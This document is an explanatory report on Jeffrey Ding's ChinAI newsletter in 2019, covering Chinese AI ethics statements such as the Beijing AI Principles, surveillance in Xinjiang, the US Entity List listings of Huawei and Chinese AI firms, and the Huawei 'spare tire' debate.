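# The ChinAI Newsletter in 2019: Chinese AI Ethics, the Huawei Listing and US–China Rivalry

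## What ChinAI was in 2019 and how it worked

ChinAI is an English-language email newsletter about artificial intelligence in China. Jeffrey Ding started it in 2018, while he was a doctoral student in international relations at Oxford. He built each issue around Chinese writing that he or a contributor had translated, such as technology press articles, policy documents, speeches and essays. By June 2019 it had more than 4,000 subscribers, according to Ding's biography on the website of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Ding testified before the commission that month. The newsletter is still running, and issue #365, *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, appeared in 2026. Ding now teaches political science at George Washington University.

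In 2019 Ding was China lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He told Costigan (2020), in *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China's AI Development*, how he had come to the subject. He had moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at the age of three and become interested in US–China relations through high-school debate. At Oxford he kept finding documents in the Chinese media that nobody writing in English had covered. His first large piece of work on the subject was *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a March 2018 report on China's strategy to lead the world in AI.

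The main statement of that strategy is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017 to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In Pandaily's *China AI with Jeff Ding* (2020), Ding describes the plan as driven above all by manufacturing and economic growth. But it also called for attention to policy and ethics, as New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* notes.

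### The language asymmetry

Ding publishes translations in his *ChinAI Newsletter* because, he argues, Chinese specialists follow English-language work on AI closely, but few English-speaking specialists can do the same with work in Chinese. He calls this the language asymmetry. In the newsletter's standing description, he grants that foreign correspondents and China scholars have useful things to say, but bets that on many questions the people who know most are Chinese people writing in Chinese.

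Ding gave his evidence in a spring 2019 review of the newsletter's first year, a version of which the technology site TechNode republished. He wrote that Chinese outlets translate and analyse important English-language material within a day or two. His examples were a report on malicious uses of AI, any breakthrough by DeepMind or OpenAI, and an op-ed on "human-centered AI" by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He attributed the speed to fierce competition among Chinese science and technology media, and named three outlets he often translated: xinzhiyuan, Leiphone and jiqizhixin. He told Costigan that about ten such outlets, which publish mainly through the messaging app WeChat, supplied roughly half of his texts.

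Ding bases this on what he sees every week as a translator and gives no count of articles in either direction, but the claim is believable. Artman, who edited TechNode and interviewed Ding for its podcast, recalled that Andrew Ng, formerly chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, had made the same observation years before. The gap was uneven, however. In *My Challenge to Bill Bishop and the Gatekeepers*, from June 2019, Ding praised DigiChina, a translation project run by Stanford and the think tank New America, for translating two new sets of Chinese AI principles into English within a day. Official documents could therefore reach English readers quickly. Trade press articles, long investigative pieces and blog posts mostly did not, and ChinAI had little competition in translating them.

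A steady flow of translation also doesn't guarantee that readers get the right information. One text in ChinAI, by a researcher at China's National University of Defense Technology, mentioned that the US military had lost control of drones in Iraq. Ding guessed in a marginal comment that the researcher meant the several hundred large American drones that had crashed since 2001. In *A Reader's Inside Look at "Cold War 2" Meme Peddling*, he passed on a more likely explanation from a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, who thought the researcher probably had in mind stories of armed ground robots turning their guns on their operators. Those false stories had circulated widely in China, where readers had access to the English-language news but some misunderstood it.

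### The parts of an issue

The 2018 issues were short. Ding's *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang*, issue #11, consisted of a few bullet points of company news, some links and a sign-off. By the autumn of 2019 an issue had several parts, all of which appear in Ding's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019*, issue #73.

The issue opens with news about the newsletter itself, followed by the feature translation, which is the main Chinese material. The email carries only a digest of the translation and links to a separate document with the full text, where readers can leave comments. (The RAND analyst's correction arrived that way.) A passage headed "context" explains who the Chinese speakers are and which institutions back them. The main takeaways follow, in this case by the contributor who wrote up the material, and then Ding's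 own thoughts, which are much more sceptical than the speeches. The issue ends with four recommended links, each with a few lines on why it is worth reading. Ding tries to feature women in at least half of the four, and in #73 he discloses that he had advised on one document he recommends.

A single ChinAI email can combine the words of a Chinese author or official, a contributor, and Ding, so the layout matters to anyone citing it. The headings usually separate them, but the contributor's takeaways in #73 mix summary of the speeches with the contributor's own doubts about them.

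Feature translations were most clearly useful when the Chinese reporters had tested something themselves. Ding's issue #54 completed the translation of a long jiqizhixin investigation into payment by face scan. The story began with someone whose roommate had scanned their face as they slept and emptied their account. The reporters then tested on twelve phones whether the two main Chinese payment services would accept a face with closed eyes. Alipay did on four of them. WeChat's face payment worked on only four of the phones, and it accepted closed eyes on three of those. After the reporters contacted WeChat and repeated the test, it accepted them on none. The sample was small, but the test provided first-hand evidence about a product in daily use, and the journalist who gathered it blamed the companies by name.

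### Contributors and money

Ding wrote in #73 that severe neck pain in 2018 had made him realize he could no longer translate 10,000 words every week. The newsletter's tagline changed from "weekly translations" in 2018 to "(sometimes) weekly" in 2019.

Other people did some of the work. For issue #61, *A Backlash to Social Credit Blacklists?* (August 2019), Ding shared the translation work with Ryan Soh, a stock-market analyst and first-time contributor. He also asked two specialists on Chinese law and social credit to read it before publication. Jeremy Daum of Yale pointed him to a second article, which he added. Shazeda Ahmed, a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, corrected terms of art and checked his analysis. Ding called this an "editing role" and wanted someone to fill it for every issue. The contributor to #73 chose to remain anonymous, which may have been necessary to get the material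 at all, but it means readers cannot judge that person's position or interests.

Until the summer these contributors were volunteers. In #54 Ding suggested paid subscriptions at $16 a month, which would in effect be tips because every issue would stay free. He promised a tenth of the proceeds to GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their effects. He argued that free newsletters keep public debate open to everyone, and that tipping suited a newsletter about Chinese media because Chinese readers commonly reward online writers that way. A week later he cut the proposed price to $12, compared the scheme to *The Guardian*'s, and said the money would let him pay contributors.

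About 80 people were paying by early October, and more than 100 by issue #73, when Ding offered them a document that sorted all the translations by subject as a small perk. That was perhaps one in forty of the 4,000 subscribers ChinAI had in June. If the $12 price held, they brought in about $1,200 a month, which could cover translators' fees but not a staff. ChinAI remained one person's publication, with helpers.

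### Five lessons from the first year

Ding's spring review is the nearest thing to a statement of what he thought the translations added up to. It has five points:

1. Chinese readers understand the English-speaking world's work on AI much better than English readers understand China's.
2. Western observers consistently overrate Chinese AI, in part because few of them examine what the companies are doing at a technical level.
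3. The Chinese government wants AI for "social governance" as well as for growth and military strength, so public security drives much of the industry, and some companies take part in the mass surveillance of Xinjiang.
4. Researchers and laboratories cross borders so readily that a purely national account of Chinese AI misses much of the story.
5. Chinese people care about the ethics of AI, privacy included.

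The claim about overrated capabilities drew the most attention; Vanian (2019) built a *Fortune* article, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, around it. Ding supported the claim about borders with the example of Microsoft Research Asia, a Beijing laboratory that had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns in twenty years, over 500 of whom now worked at large Chinese technology companies. The China Project, in *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019), expected the other four lessons to hold through the year but thought that AI research might soon stop being an area of active US–Chinese collaboration. Ding and The China Project can both be right, because Ding's figures describe how the Chinese industry came about, not whether the two governments would let the exchange continue.

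The review also covers public security, the subject of issue #44. It cites a ranking of China's top 100 AI companies by the consultancy Yiou, in which firms that combine AI with security made up the largest group. It names two makers of facial recognition software, SenseTime and Megvii, as participants in the policing of Xinjiang, the far-western region where China is accused of interning more than a million people, mainly Uyghur Muslims. The evidence on Megvii goes back to issue #11 and an August 2017 security trade fair in Urumqi, the regional capital. Ding wrote that the company "apparently" emerged from the fair as an official technical support unit of a police video laboratory, but conceded that it is hard to tell what happens at trade shows. Such a title establishes a formal tie to the police but doesn't show which systems they were running. Ding also cautioned that the limits of the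 software, the cost of cameras and the shortage of computing power restrict how far anyone can track people continuously and in real time.

A data leak in February 2019, which ChinAI covered in issue #47 on 25 March, gave a more direct view. Caixin Global's *Shenzhen Facial Recognition Firm Remains Silent After Major Data Leak Revealed* describes the case. Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, found that SenseNets, a facial recognition company in Shenzhen, had left a database of more than 2.5 million people online without a password. It held their identity card numbers, photographs, addresses, employers and whereabouts over the previous 24 hours. The South China Morning Post reported that the people were in Xinjiang. Gevers's foundation had warned the company in July 2018 and received no reply. That month SenseTime, which had set up SenseNets with the camera maker NetPosa, sold its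 49 per cent stake without giving a reason. Whatever the obstacles to continuous tracking, a private contractor was already logging the movements of millions of people.

### What one editor's choices can show

Ding chose or approved the texts, and his views could have influenced the selection. That is not a serious problem when a translation is used to refute a generalisation, because a few real counterexamples are enough. For instance, Ding reports that a Chinese research centre graded the privacy policies of 1,550 websites and apps, which is sufficient to refute the claim that Chinese people do not care about privacy.

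However, even a large number of well-chosen articles can't show how common an opinion is. About half of the articles Ding chose came from outlets that write for people in or near the technology business, so ChinAI is a better guide to what informed professionals were arguing about than to what the public thought. Censorship had also filtered the material before he saw it. In #54, Ding himself objected when Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter *Sinocism*, relayed a reading of a single article in a Communist Party journal as an account of "the Chinese texts." By the same standard, a single issue of ChinAI can't be taken to represent Chinese writing in general.

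The main text of the social credit translation in #61 was a newspaper commentary about a teacher in Shandong whom the authorities had put on a credit blacklist for beating pupils with textbooks. The commentator thought that blacklists were the wrong remedy and would make a mess of the law. Ding expected such open criticism to surprise his readers, and suggested that their surprise came from a dehumanising picture of China. But he had found the article through another newsletter, which had chosen it because it criticised the system, and it had appeared on people.cn, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper. The article is therefore good evidence that this much criticism was permissible in August 2019, but not that many people shared it.

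At the foot of the issue, Ding later added notes on a survey by the political scientist Genia Kostka. Of her 2,209 respondents across China, 80 per cent approved of social credit systems, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. These figures also need care, because most respondents had used a commercial credit score and only 7 per cent reported taking part in a local government scheme. Many may therefore have been approving of something quite unlike a blacklist for teachers.

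## The Beijing AI Principles and the other Chinese ethics statements of 2019

Soon after Ding's spring review, three Chinese bodies published statements on AI ethics in less than four weeks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a new research institute, and its partners released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019. On 31 May China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released a draft code of self-discipline, the Joint Pledge. An expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight Governance Principles on 17 June. None of these documents is law. They are relevant to Ding's claim that Chinese people care about AI ethics, though some of the companies involved were also selling surveillance systems to the state.

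### Who stood behind the Beijing AI Principles

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, and BAAI, then six months old, led the release. Beijing's science and technology commission and the Haidian district government had set up BAAI with support from the ministry, leading universities and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and Megvii, according to the context passage in Ding's issue #73.

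The official English text of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* lists the endorsers as Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league. The list names no company, though it ends with "etc." Other accounts count Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the endorsers, but according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), they took part as members of the league.

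The official text and Xinhua both date the release to 25 May, but TechNode's commentary *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) and several later accounts give 28 May. Xinhua was already paraphrasing the document on 26 May, so the launch must have been on the 25th. The text probably went online on the 28th.

The State Council, China's cabinet, neither wrote nor endorsed the principles. TechNode thought the ministry had very likely approved them, and Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes them as ministry-backed and the product of wide consultation. In *Beijing's AI Principles*, greentfrapp (2019), a blogger who worked from the Chinese original, found no significant difference from the official English version apart from some mistranslations. The blogger took the English version as a sign that the drafters also wanted an international audience.

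### The fifteen principles

Seven principles concern research and development. The drafters want AI to benefit all humanity and the environment, and developers to respect "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights". Developers should take concrete action against the ethical, legal and social risks of their products. They should also control technical risks, make systems as fair, transparent and accountable as they can, and design for people whom AI would otherwise neglect. The last principle encourages open platforms to prevent data monopolies.

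The three principles on use are shorter. Users should know enough to run a system as its designers intended and to avoid misusing it. People affected by a system should give informed consent and have a way to withdraw their data or leave the service when something unexpected happens. They should also get education and training to help them adapt, emotionally as well as technically.

Five principles cover governance. The drafters ask for caution in promoting applications that could have a huge effect on employment, which is notable because their institute was set up to speed the growth of AI. They also ask for cooperation across disciplines and borders, rules that governments revise as the technology changes, more detailed guidelines for particular fields, and long-term planning.

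The clause headed "Control Risks" calls for continuous work on the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems. It covers the data, the system itself and the surroundings it runs in. The clause sets no level of risk at which a developer should stop and names nobody to check compliance. The Joint Pledge is more concrete. Its Article 5 requires that people be able to supervise a system and take it over promptly if they are losing control of it.

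The clause on harmony and cooperation calls for cooperation to prevent a "malicious AI race." The drafters don't define the phrase or say whether the racers would be companies or countries. The word "malicious" leaves room for ordinary competition, which is convenient for institutions carrying out the 2017 national AI plan. Clark (2019), who was then at OpenAI and writes the newsletter *Import AI*, remarked on the heavy emphasis on international cooperation at a time of rising tension between countries. Neither the Joint Pledge nor the Governance Principles mentions a race.

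The same clause invokes a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". According to Nesta, Zeng explains this through the idea of harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which all forms of life evolve together instead of competing. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), from the Berlin think tank MERICS, instead treats harmony, along with the "community of common destiny" in the preamble, as part of a political project to keep the regime stable and promote its interests abroad. Both readings could be right, since the Party can use a phrase for political ends even if its author meant it sincerely.

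The final principle encourages continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work, and of superintelligence, which would far surpass them. It also asks for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. TechNode cited this clause as one reason the Beijing document had more substance than the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had issued a few days earlier. The drafters committed no money to the research and did not describe the dangers. Still, a state-backed Chinese institute was now calling for serious study of superintelligence when many people elsewhere regarded it as science fiction.

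### The Joint Pledge and the Governance Principles

| | Beijing AI Principles | Joint Pledge | Governance Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Zeng Yi as lead drafter; BAAI led the release | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | Expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Standing | Research institute with city and ministry backing | "Pseudo-official" industry body | Most official of the three |
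| Form | 15 principles | Draft of 18 articles, open for comment until 30 June | 8 principles |
| Future AI | Names AGI and superintelligence | "Potential risks" of AI development | Risks from "increasingly advanced AI" |
| Enforcement | None | Voluntary signature and self-discipline | None, but asks for an accountability mechanism |

New America describes the alliance as "pseudo-official." The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the group that founded the alliance in 2017. By 2019 the alliance had more than 250 regular members, and its 29 vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The Joint Pledge therefore came from a different ministry's network than the other two documents.

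The alliance's draft reads more like a code of conduct than the Beijing AI Principles do. Signatories would carry out ethical reviews, help make principles such as privacy and explainability measurable, and test their algorithms to prevent discrimination by race, gender, nationality, age or religious belief. They would also "accept society's supervision", but the alliance did not name an inspector or set a penalty. New America could not tell whether all the members would sign a final version.

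New America's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) lists the seven members of the committee behind the Governance Principles. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired it. The others included Zeng, BAAI's dean Huang Tiejun, and executives from the online retailer JD.com and from Megvii. According to Xue, the ministry set up the committee in March 2019, but *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives the date as February.

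As might be expected with Zeng and Huang involved, much of the Beijing text has a counterpart in the Governance Principles, including the provisions on open platforms, revoking consent and research into future risks. But the committee left out the words "AGI" and "superintelligence" and added the condition that international cooperation should show "full respect for each country's principles and practices". That would give any government, including China's, grounds to reject foreign criticism of how it uses AI.

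The committee based its first principle on both "safeguarding societal security" and "respecting human rights". MERICS warns against reading those words as a liberal democrat would. It says societal security means stability and puts collective wellbeing, as the Party defines it, above individual freedom.

The phrase "secure/safe and controllable" (*anquan kekong*, 安全可控), which heads Article 5 of the Joint Pledge and the fifth Governance Principle, is similarly hard to translate. *Anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against attackers, and New America's translators used the slash to keep both senses. The official English of the Beijing AI Principles uses "security" for data, "safety and security" for the system, and "safety" for its surroundings. *Kekong* means "controllable", without specifying by whom. In Article 5 the controllers are the people supervising a machine, but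 New America also points out that the phrase fits broader trends in Chinese digital governance, where the state wants control too. Translating the phrase simply as "AI safety" leaves out both security against attackers and control.

### ChinAI on the principles and on BAAI

ChinAI covered the Beijing AI Principles in issue #52, according to issue #73. *Artificial Intelligence and China*, a January 2020 reading list from Ding's research group (Ding, Fischer and colleagues, 2020), called the principles "arguably the most significant document on AI ethics" to have come out of China so far. The four compilers did not explain why they ranked them above the more official Governance Principles. TechNode had quoted one of the compilers, Chris Byrd, in June 2019 as saying that the world had enough AI principles and needed to get into the details.

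Ding was sceptical about BAAI's technical work. At its autumn 2019 conference, which drew 1,500 people, Huang said the institute had released the world's largest dataset for object detection (locating and labelling things in images). Ding checked the paper that introduced the dataset, Objects365, and found that the dataset was Megvii's. The supervising author was Megvii's chief scientist, and the researchers thanked BAAI only for support, alongside two established government funding schemes. BAAI also planned ten joint laboratories with companies and had already opened two, with Megvii and JD.com. Ding asked why those companies wouldn't just work with a university.

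His "cynical take" was that BAAI mostly offered publicity that let bureaucrats believe they were doing exciting things with AI. He found Shenzhen's Peng Cheng Lab, the other subject of the issue, more interesting. But he said he did not mean to dismiss BAAI's work on ethics and safety.

The Objects365 case is good evidence that Huang took too much credit for one dataset, but weaker evidence about BAAI as a whole. The institute was a year old and planned to fund 300 scholars at about $71,000 a year. Ding acknowledged that BAAI might be contributing money or coordination. By 2021, MERICS was describing it as China's leading AI research institute.

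### Do Chinese people care about privacy and AI ethics?

Ding had been arguing since 2018 that English speakers had overlooked Chinese debate on AI ethics. *The Bostrom of China*, issue #14, presented a long essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The title refers to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher best known for his work on superintelligence. Zhao discussed nearer-term worries such as unemployment and AI weapons, but he also regarded superintelligence as a threat to human existence. He wanted energy so plentiful that people and machines would not compete for it, and a mechanism that would destroy an AI system if it tried to alter its own programming. He also thought the problem needed a new kind of world politics, based on the old Chinese idea of "all under heaven".

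Zhou Zhihua, who runs a laboratory at Nanjing University, went further in an article for the China Computer Federation. According to Ding's summary in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (2019), Zhou argued that researchers should stay away from strong AI even if it is possible. Ding later said in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), that finding the article had significantly changed his mind about how much Chinese thinking on the subject might exist, because nobody had looked for it before. He also admitted that the "Bostrom of China" label was a headline to attract readers, and that China probably had no equivalent yet of his own institute at Oxford.

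Zhao and Zhou alone refute the claim that nobody in China discusses these risks. Institutions were also taking an interest. Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019) reported that the roboticist Chen Xiaoping was setting up an ethics committee within the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and drawing up guidelines.

On privacy, Ding's review cited a dispute over Huawei's Honor Magic phone, in which Tencent accused Huawei of infringing users' privacy and asked the industry ministry to intervene. This is the weakest of his examples, because Tencent had commercial reasons to keep a rival away from its users' data. Better evidence comes from a survey of 8,000 people by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent's research arm, in which 76.3 per cent saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy (Soo 2018, *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy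 concerns in China*). When Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in 2018 that Chinese people were more willing to trade privacy for convenience, social media users attacked him, according to MERICS.

These examples mostly concern companies. Ding told Vanian there is a "crucial distinction" between consumer privacy and civil liberties, meaning protection from the government. In the podcast he said that Chinese discussions of privacy deal mainly with leaked financial data and careless companies, and much less with a right against state surveillance. That is a fair description of what people publish, but it can't establish what they think, because criticising a company is much safer in China than criticising the police.

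### The objection from surveillance

TechNode believed that Zeng's team had written the Beijing AI Principles in good faith, but found them hard to take seriously given how China was using AI. In May 2019, the month the principles were launched, Alibaba brought its "smart city" system to Shanghai, with 1,100 facial recognition cameras. In August 2018, researchers with state science funding had published models for identifying a person's ethnicity from an image. MERICS later reported that Alibaba had developed software that could identify Uyghurs. Alibaba was a vice-chair of the alliance whose draft pledge would have barred discrimination by race and religion.

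Megvii was in an even more awkward position because its executive Yin Qi sat on the committee that wrote the Governance Principles, while the company had the ties to the Xinjiang police that Ding had described. In October 2019 the US government put Megvii on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. Megvii also announced its own ethics committee, with a whistleblowing procedure, but one of the foreign members it listed says he never joined.

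Ding conceded that the statements "don't have teeth" unless someone enforces them or pays for research and meetings between scientists. He added that American companies behave similarly, publishing principles on facial recognition and then pursuing profit. This is a convincing account of corporate motives, but it doesn't answer the point about Xinjiang, where the customer was a state interning people on a huge scale. MERICS agrees that every country has a gap between principle and practice, but considers China's particularly wide because the Party relies on AI for political control.

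TechNode replied, more practically, that no AI norm can work without China, so other countries should welcome its participation. This argument does not require trusting any of the signatories.

MERICS also explains how sincere ethical concern can coexist with mass surveillance. The leadership regards security and stability as the highest collective goods, so by its own moral standards it can protect most citizens from careless companies while using the same technology to surveil a minority that the Party calls a terrorist threat. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that the statements were simply propaganda, and it also predicts which of their promises would become law.

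### From principles to rules

Protections went furthest on consumer privacy. The Civil Code and a set of data protection rules tightened the conditions under which companies could collect faces and other biometric data, and the legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law in August 2021. Consent is central to that law, as it was to the 2019 statements, but MERICS gives angry consumers much of the credit for the protections. In 2019 a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for requiring face scans at the gate, and won. That August, users also protested against ZAO, an app that put their faces into film clips. Regulators then required online services to label audio and video made with deep learning. The draft of the 2021 law also covered state bodies, but MERICS expected it to do little to limit surveillance, since officials could always invoke national security.

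Ethical review, which the Joint Pledge had left to the companies, may also become compulsory for AI that could endanger people or sway public opinion. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, lists a draft regulation that would require it.

Concern about losing control of AI has reached the top of China's government, but it has led to more speeches, pledges and testing than law. In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other companies signed a safety pledge that proposed a system for testing models. China Media Project cautions against treating the pledge as proof that China shares Western safety aims, as it says Clark, now at Anthropic, does. In March 2026 Ding devoted issue #351 to a new round of AI safety evaluations by CAICT, the think tank that led the founding of the alliance behind the Joint Pledge. MIRI's *Promising Signals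 on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping telling the World AI Conference in July 2026 that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Xi also called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control.

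## The Huawei listing and the strategies of Chinese AI companies

On 16 May 2019, nine days before BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles, the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which made it very hard for the company to buy American technology. Huawei is best known for phones and telecommunications equipment, but it was also one of the few Chinese companies that designed AI chips. In October the government added SenseTime, Megvii and other AI companies to the list. By then ChinAI had translated two essays arguing that China's technology giants had neglected the foundations of AI, and the listings made it urgent to fix that weakness.

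### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps the list. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology that fall under US export regulations needs a licence from BIS. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides whom to list. According to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It doesn't need a court's verdict. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

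The list restricts what people may send to a company, not what they may buy from it. *Chinese Reaction to Fall 2019 U.S. AI-Related Initiatives*, a digest from CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Ding was also a fellow, too broadly describes listing as a ban on doing business with the company. According to JD Supra, a website for law firms' briefings, the controls also cover foreign goods and software with more than a minimal share of US content. They did not cover products below that threshold, so Huawei could keep buying many foreign-made chips until 2020.

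### The 2019 listings

In May BIS listed Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon, its chip design company. As an example of Huawei's conduct, BIS cited US criminal charges on 13 counts, including causing banking and other services to reach Iran in breach of US sanctions. The example did not concern AI or 5G mobile networks. BIS added the affiliates because it expected Huawei to use them to get round the restrictions. It also set a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials normally refuse a licence.

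MERICS's *China Update No. 9/2019* (2019) reports that Google withdrew Huawei's Android licence the following Monday, 20 May. A 90-day temporary licence from the U.S. Department of Commerce took effect the same day. *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019) explains that it allowed exporters to support existing networks and phones, while other exports still faced the presumption of denial. Bishop (2019) disagreed with people who saw this as a reprieve for Huawei, writing in *No reprieve for Huawei; Protracted war; PRC buying Ukrainian military tech* that the relief was for network operators in the US and elsewhere who depended on Huawei's equipment and needed time to adjust.

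The decisions of August support Bishop's view. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) extended the temporary licence to 18 November, which gave Huawei's customers more time. At the same time, the bureau's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List and Revision of Entries* (2019) listed 46 more affiliates, again because of the risk that Huawei would use them to evade the controls. The affiliates that lost access to US technology included Huawei research institutes in Beijing, Hangzhou, Chengdu and Xi'an and two more parts of HiSilicon.

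The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a different reason for the listings it announced on 7 October, which took effect two days later. They covered 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu made facial recognition software, iFlytek worked on speech recognition, and Hikvision and Dahua sold surveillance cameras. The other two were Meiya Pico, a data recovery firm, and Yixin. In *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), BIS tied all 28 to human rights abuses in the "mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It cited only US foreign policy interests, not a threat to national security. It gave no evidence for individual companies, so the notice doesn't show what each had supplied to the police.

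### Tencent's data and "really doing AI"

In his spring review, Ding used the two essays to support his claim that Western observers overrate Chinese AI. He contrasted them with headlines about Chinese technology giants outspending Silicon Valley.

Li Guofei, a respected thinker among Chinese investors, interviewed people inside Tencent, the company that owns WeChat. According to Ding, Li found that Tencent's departments treated customer data as their "private property". For instance, the department whose algorithms placed advertisements on WeChat could not see the WeChat team's data. Tencent's profiles of its users were therefore "very imprecise", and Li thought the company had "pitifully few" engineers who worked only on improving algorithms.

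If Li was right, counting a Chinese company's users is a poor way to judge its AI, because data that its engineers can't combine is of limited use to them. But his evidence came from interviews, and "pitifully few" is imprecise. Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Tencent put Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, in charge of new departments for AI infrastructure and large language models. This reorganisation suggests that Tencent also came to see its structure as a problem, though it can't confirm Li's account of the earlier structure.

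The other essay, "Only Baidu and Huawei are Really Doing AI", appeared in January 2019 on Huxiu, a Chinese technology site. A chart published with it, described by TechNode (2019), sorted nearly 200 companies into infrastructure, technology and applications, and traced their links to Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. MIT Technology Review's *The future of China’s AI industry is in the hands of just* (2019) linked to Ding's translation and used the chart to report that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had invested in 53 per cent of 190 major AI companies. According to Ding's summary, the Huxiu writer complained that the four giants had promoted a top-heavy industry, in which few companies made chips or deep learning frameworks.

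A deep learning framework is software that lets programmers build neural networks from ready-made parts. Baidu had one, PaddlePaddle, and Huawei had launched its Ascend series of AI chips in 2018. But DigiChina's *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?*, by Helen Toner and Lorand Laskai, found that PaddlePaddle trailed the American frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch by a factor of 3 to 10 on various measures of activity on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The South China Morning Post's *China’s reliance on US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions* counted 264 direct contributors to PaddlePaddle, against more than 2,000 for TensorFlow. TensorFlow's users included large Chinese companies such as JD.com and Meituan.

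Huxiu's standard was harsh, because a company can do serious AI work with chips it has bought and a framework it has downloaded for free. Some people in the industry told the South China Morning Post that China had no need to reinvent the wheel. That was sensible as long as nobody could cut off Chinese companies' access to existing technology, but after May 2019 they could no longer assume that.

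### The "spare tire" dispute

Huawei responded to the listing by saying it had prepared for it. HiSilicon's chief executive, He Tingbo, told staff in a letter that soon leaked that the company had foreseen years earlier that the US might cut it off. Zhao and Qin (2019) report in *Huawei Prepares ‘Alternative Chips’ to Cope With U.S. Ban* that HiSilicon had developed alternative chips for an emergency it never expected to happen and would now put them all into use. Huawei called them "spare tires". Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, sounded less defiant. In remarks translated in a16z's *Field Notes*, he said he wanted to keep growing with American suppliers, but that Huawei had backup plans if supplies ran into trouble.

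A week after the letter leaked, an anonymous article by someone who claimed to be a former senior employee in Huawei's research division went viral on WeChat and then disappeared from it. Schneider translated it for his own newsletter in *Huawei Will Die Without American IP; Why Amazon Failed in China*. TechNode ran a condensed version but could not establish where the piece had first appeared.

The author did not deny that Huawei had spare tires, but thought they would not work. Staff in the departments developing them had poor prospects and smaller bonuses, so the work suffered. HiSilicon could not design even half the chips that Huawei needed. American companies had a near monopoly on chip design software, and many chip architectures needed foreign licences. But the author's main argument was that a chip needs an ecosystem of compilers, operating systems, applications and many users who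 will put up with its faults. No other country had adopted the 3G mobile standard that China built. The author gave Huawei a 1 per cent chance of survival if the US cut it off.

Neither side was neutral. He Tingbo had staff to reassure, and nobody has confirmed who the critic was, though the argument about ecosystems doesn't depend on that. The 1 per cent is better read as a figure of speech. Schneider's English headline also overstated the article's claim by using "there's no chance" where the Chinese means roughly that spare-tire chips are not as rosy as people imagine.

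Accounts also differ on how long Huawei had been preparing. The anonymous author thought Huawei started after seeing what US sanctions had done to its rival ZTE. RUSI's *Huawei's ‘Spare Tyre 2.0’ and the Limits of US Sanctions* traces the strategy to 2003, when Huawei failed to sell itself to the American company Motorola. Huawei founded HiSilicon the next year and began work on an operating system in 2012. These dates support Huawei's story, but RUSI could not confirm that Ren used the phrase "spare tyre" publicly before May 2019, when the company had good reason to present its past decisions as foresight.

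Huawei showed the operating system, HarmonyOS, on 9 August. The Los Angeles Times' *Huawei rolls out home-grown operating system to replace Android amid the trade* (2019) reported that it would go into cars, watches and computers first, because Huawei still preferred Android for phones. This was to be expected from the critic's argument, since an Android phone came with an ecosystem.

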